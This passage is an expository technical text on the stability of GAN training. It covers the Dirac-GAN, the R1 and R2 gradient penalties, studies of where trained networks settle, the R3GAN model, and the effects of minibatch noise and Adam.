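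The Dirac-GAN has the same two cross terms, with $\psi$ in place of $a$ and $\theta$ in place of $\delta$, but lacks the damping term $-\tfrac12a$. That term comes from the curvature of the logarithm applied to the real example's score. In the Dirac-GAN this score is $\psi\cdot0=0$ for every $\psi$, so the term vanishes. In Nagarajan and Kolter's notation, $Q=\tfrac12\mathbb E[x^2]=0$.

The same problem arises with real images if they lie on a low-dimensional surface. The discriminator's score can be constant along the surface but change steeply perpendicular to it, and the loss does not penalize this slope. The slope then pushes the generator's samples off the surface even when they already have the same distribution as the real images.

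Adding Gaussian noise with variance $v$ to both real and generated samples restores the damping, because the score then varies over the noisy data and $Q$ becomes $v/2$. For the Dirac-GAN, Mescheder and colleagues find that the rotation disappears at $v=2$.

### Penalising the slope at the data

A penalty on the slope itself has a similar effect without noise. Mescheder and colleagues simplified an earlier penalty by Roth and colleagues into two versions, which they subtract from the discriminator's objective:

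$$R_1=\frac\gamma2\,\mathbb E_{x\sim p_d}\|\nabla_xa(x)\|^2,\qquad R_2=\frac\gamma2\,\mathbb E_{x\sim p_g}\|\nabla_xa(x)\|^2 .$$

In the Dirac-GAN both equal $\tfrac\gamma2\psi^2$, which adds the term $-\gamma\psi$ to the discriminator's equation. The eigenvalues of the original GAN become

$$\lambda=-\frac\gamma2\pm\sqrt{\frac{\gamma^2}4-\frac14}.$$

When $\gamma=\tfrac12$, the penalty adds exactly the same damping as the logarithm does in function space. The table shows the effect for simultaneous steps of size 0.1 near the solution.

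| Penalty weight $\gamma$ | Eigenvalues | Long-run change in error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $\pm0.50i$ | Doubles in 555 rounds |
| 0.1 | $-0.05\pm0.50i$ | Halves in 184 rounds |
| 1 | $-0.5$ (twice) | Halves in 14 rounds |
| 10 | $-0.025$ and $-9.97$ | Halves in 276 rounds |

The rotation stops at $\gamma=1$. A much larger penalty keeps the discriminator so flat that the generator gets almost no gradient. For the Wasserstein GAN, the last term under the root is 1 instead of $\tfrac14$, so the rotation stops at $\gamma=2$.

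In function space, rare examples remain almost undamped. In the Dirac-GAN, the designer sets the damping through $\gamma$. In a large network, however, $R_1$ also averages over the data, so it barely damps a weight that affects the slope only near rare examples. Together, the penalty and the logarithm's curvature damp every weight direction that changes either the score or its slope on the data.

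Neither penalty changes the ideal solution, where the discriminator is flat. The usual gradient penalty for Wasserstein GANs is instead smallest when the discriminator's slope is 1. In the Dirac-GAN, this penalty pushes $\psi$ away from zero even when the generator is perfect, and Mescheder and colleagues show that training with it does not converge there.

They also prove a general theorem that, with $R_1$ or $R_2$ and small enough learning rates, both simultaneous and alternating steps converge exponentially fast from any starting point close enough to the solution. The theorem no longer requires the generated samples to cover the same region as the data, but it still requires a generator that can match the data exactly and a discriminator that can detect every small deviation from the solution. It does not give the size of the region of convergence.

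In tests on four two-dimensional distributions with six architectures, the two penalties gave slightly smaller Wasserstein distances to the data than unregularised training or the gradient penalty with target slope 1. On images, including all 1,000 ImageNet classes and faces at 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, unregularised training quickly collapsed to a few kinds of image, while training with $R_1$ was stable.

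### Where trained networks settle

The local theorems describe weights near an ideal solution, and a trained GAN may not be near one. Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, examined where training ends. They trained GANs with the non-saturating loss and Wasserstein GANs with a gradient penalty on three datasets: 10,000 points from a mixture of two Gaussians, the MNIST digits and CIFAR-10. Their networks ranged from a single hidden layer of 100 units for the mixture to a residual network for CIFAR-10.

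At the end of training, they computed the largest eigenvalues of the Jacobian of the joint update, which show whether the pair of networks is stable and how much it rotates. They also computed the largest eigenvalues of each player's Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of its own loss, to see whether that player is at a minimum with the other held fixed.

Most runs ended near a stable point of the joint dynamics, and all of them showed rotation. But in every case the generator's Hessian had clearly negative eigenvalues, so the generator was at a saddle point of its own loss and could have lowered it by moving alone. These end points were therefore not local Nash equilibria. The images were good all the same:

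| Model | MNIST Inception score | CIFAR-10 Inception score |
|---|---|---|
| Non-saturating GAN | 8.97 | 7.33 |
| Wasserstein GAN with gradient penalty | 9.46 | 7.65 |

Real MNIST digits score 9.9 with the same classifier. The result agrees with Farnia and Ozdaglar's test, in which the generator lowered its objective as soon as they froze the discriminator.

Berard and colleagues computed only the largest eigenvalues. One clearly negative eigenvalue among these is enough to rule out a Nash equilibrium, but the evidence for stability is weaker, because an eigenvalue they did not compute could correspond to an unstable direction. The Wasserstein GAN trained on the Gaussian mixture ended at an unstable point, yet performed about as well as the stable runs.

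A generator and discriminator trained together can be stable at a point where one of them alone would not be, because the discriminator changes the generator's loss as the generator moves. A direction that lowers the generator's loss at first may later raise it. Berard and colleagues compare this with a ball that stays on a saddle because the saddle rotates fast enough.

### Simultaneous training as the explanation

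Schäfer, Zheng and Anandkumar (2019), in *Implicit competitive regularization in GANs*, go further and argue that this kind of stability is why GANs work. They reject the view that the generator succeeds by minimising a divergence computed by an optimal discriminator. Without a slope limit, such a discriminator cannot rank generators, because it almost always separates real from generated images perfectly. With a slope limit, its comparison depends on the pixelwise distance that Stanczuk and colleagues also criticised.

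A companion post, *How do GANs generate?* (2020), illustrates their alternative with the game

$$\min_x\max_y\;x^2+10xy+y^2 .$$

For a fixed $x$, the maximising player gains by moving $y$ towards infinity, so $y=0$ is the worst choice when $x=0$. With step sizes of 0.09 for $x$ and 0.01 for $y$, simultaneous steps still converge to $(0,0)$, because each move of $y$ away from zero causes a move of $x$ that reverses the gain. The pair spirals inward, and the error halves every 18 rounds. If $x$ stayed at zero, $y$ would grow by 2 percent per round. With equal step sizes of 0.01, the pair spirals outward by about 0.5 percent per round.

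Convergence thus requires the maximising player to be slow, whereas a fast discriminator helped in function space. The function-space objective is concave in the discriminator's outputs, so a faster discriminator approaches its maximum sooner. Here the objective is convex in $y$, so gradient ascent moves $y$ away from the equilibrium, and does so sooner when $y$ is faster.

Schäfer and colleagues conclude that simultaneous training stabilises generators whose flaws the discriminator is slow to learn to detect. They also hypothesise that discriminators learn to detect visually obvious flaws first. If so, training stabilises generators whose flaws people also find hard to see. According to the companion post, nobody has rigorously verified this hypothesis.

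The post's main test used a GAN trained on MNIST until it produced good images and stopped improving. Training only the discriminator from that point changed it much faster than training both networks did, and greatly reduced its loss. Once the generator could update in response, the discriminator's loss rose sharply. This supports the claim that the interaction between the two networks had held the discriminator in place. But even joint training had not fully converged, and the post suggests that the interaction only slows divergence.

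They also tried competitive gradient descent, in which each player's step accounts for the other's response. On CIFAR-10, with a standard Wasserstein GAN architecture, this method without explicit regularisation gave better and more consistent Inception scores than training with the usual penalties. This shows that accounting for the other player's response helps, but it does not test the hypothesis about visible flaws.

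The case against using an optimal discriminator is stronger than the case for simultaneous training. Stanczuk and colleagues' finding that a more accurate critic can lead to worse generated faces fits the case against optimality well. But simultaneous training may not explain why a suboptimal critic works, at least for simple data. In the eight-Gaussian experiment of Franceschi and colleagues, the critic's architecture and limited training supplied a useful gradient without any continuing interaction between the players.

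### Both penalties in a modern GAN

*The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) introduces R3GAN, a current model built around a loss with a local convergence guarantee. The loss combines $R_1$ and $R_2$ with the paired loss, which compares the scores of a real and a generated example.

The paired loss removes the bad basins that Sun and colleagues found, but it does not stop the cycling. In the Dirac-GAN, the real example always has a score of zero, so the paired loss gives the same equations as the original loss, and training still circles endlessly. With either penalty, training converges locally. The paper's eigenvalue formula is missing a square on one term, which would make the rotation end at $\gamma=1.41$ instead of 1.

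For general networks, Huang and colleagues adapt the proof of Mescheder and colleagues. The paired loss depends only on differences between scores, so the discriminator may settle at any constant score on the data, not just zero. The matrix $Q$ now depends on how the weights change the score differences between pairs of real examples. The rest of the argument is the same, and it requires only one penalty.

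In practice one penalty was not enough. Huang and colleagues trained a small residual network on the stacked MNIST digits, with their 1,000 classes.

| Loss | Classes generated | KL divergence from the uniform distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Paired, $R_1$ and $R_2$ | 1,000 | 0.078 |
| Original, $R_1$ and $R_2$ | 693 | 0.927 |
| Paired, $R_1$ only | Diverged | Diverged |
| Original, $R_1$ only | Diverged | Diverged |

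Changing $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 100 did not stop training from failing with the paired loss and $R_1$ alone. In each failed run, the discriminator's gradient at the generated samples exploded. The local theorem assumes that these samples are already close to the data, where $R_1$ limits the discriminator's slope. Early in training they are far from the data, and a penalty at the real images has little effect on the discriminator near them. The two parts of the loss had fairly distinct effects in the ablation, where the second penalty made training stable and pairing recovered the missing classes.

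$R_1$ alone does not always fail. A stripped-down version of StyleGAN2, an earlier face generator, trained stably with it on photographs of faces. Switching to the new loss lowered this version's Fréchet inception distance only from 12.46 to 11.65. Modernising the network then lowered it to 7.05, compared with 7.52 for the full StyleGAN2 after the same amount of training. Most of the improvement in image quality therefore came from the architecture, though Huang and colleagues argue that the stable loss made the architectural changes possible.

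With longer training and tuned settings, the model reached the following distances. The comparisons are with the best earlier GANs and diffusion models in the paper's tables, excluding GANs that use a pretrained ImageNet classifier.

| Dataset | R3GAN | Earlier GAN | Diffusion model (network evaluations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, 256 pixels | 2.75 | 3.78 | 4.98 (200) |
| Faces, 64 pixels | 1.95 | 2.52 | 2.39 (79) |
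| CIFAR-10 | 1.96 | 2.42 | 2.48 (35) |
| ImageNet, 64 pixels | 2.09 | 4.06 | 2.23 (79) |

R3GAN needs one network evaluation per image. GANs with a pretrained ImageNet classifier in the discriminator scored better still, with 1.85 on CIFAR-10, but the distance is also computed with such a classifier, which favours them. Huang and colleagues did not test higher-resolution ImageNet images or text-to-image generation. Later in 2025, *Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* adopted the model for embryo images, citing its stability.

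### Minibatch noise and Adam

A stable solution is not enough to make training settle when the gradients are noisy. The function-space theorems use exact subgradients and shrinking step sizes. Nagarajan and Kolter allow noise with bounded variance but need the same shrinking steps. Their paper prints the condition on the step-size sums the wrong way round. In one of their MNIST experiments, Berard and colleagues kept the learning rates fixed at 0.0002 for the generator and 0.00005 for the discriminator, using batches of 100 images for 100,000 iterations.

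The Dirac-GAN shows what a constant step does. Suppose that each player's gradient has independent noise with standard deviation $s$. With a small step $\alpha$ and penalty weight $\gamma$, the generator's point ends up fluctuating around the data with a variance of about

$$\alpha s^2\Big(\frac1\gamma+2\gamma\Big).$$

For $\alpha=0.1$, $\gamma=1$ and $s=0.1$, the typical error is 0.055, however long training lasts. Halving the step halves the variance but doubles the time needed to reach that level. Berard and colleagues saw this persistent movement when training on images, so they based their plots of rotation on several nearby end points.

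Adam, the usual optimiser for GANs, departs further from the theory. It divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's recent size, so its steps do not shrink in proportion to the gradients. In the chain-rule calculation, this replaces $JJ^{\mathsf T}$ with $JSJ^{\mathsf T}$, where $S$ is a diagonal matrix of positive scaling factors. The product still has no negative eigenvalues, but $S$ depends on past gradients and keeps changing, so the convergence proof based on the weighted distance $V$ no longer applies.

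Adam also averages gradients over time, and in a rotating game the older gradients point in outdated directions. Even with Adam's rescaling left out, if both players in the unpenalised Dirac-GAN give the previous average a weight of 0.9, Adam's usual setting, the error doubles in about 52 rounds instead of 555 without averaging. Huang and colleagues switched this averaging off. Berard and colleagues kept it but also tested ExtraAdam, which adds an extrapolation step. On CIFAR-10 with the non-saturating loss, Adam ended at an unstable point, while ExtraAdam reached one that appeared stable.
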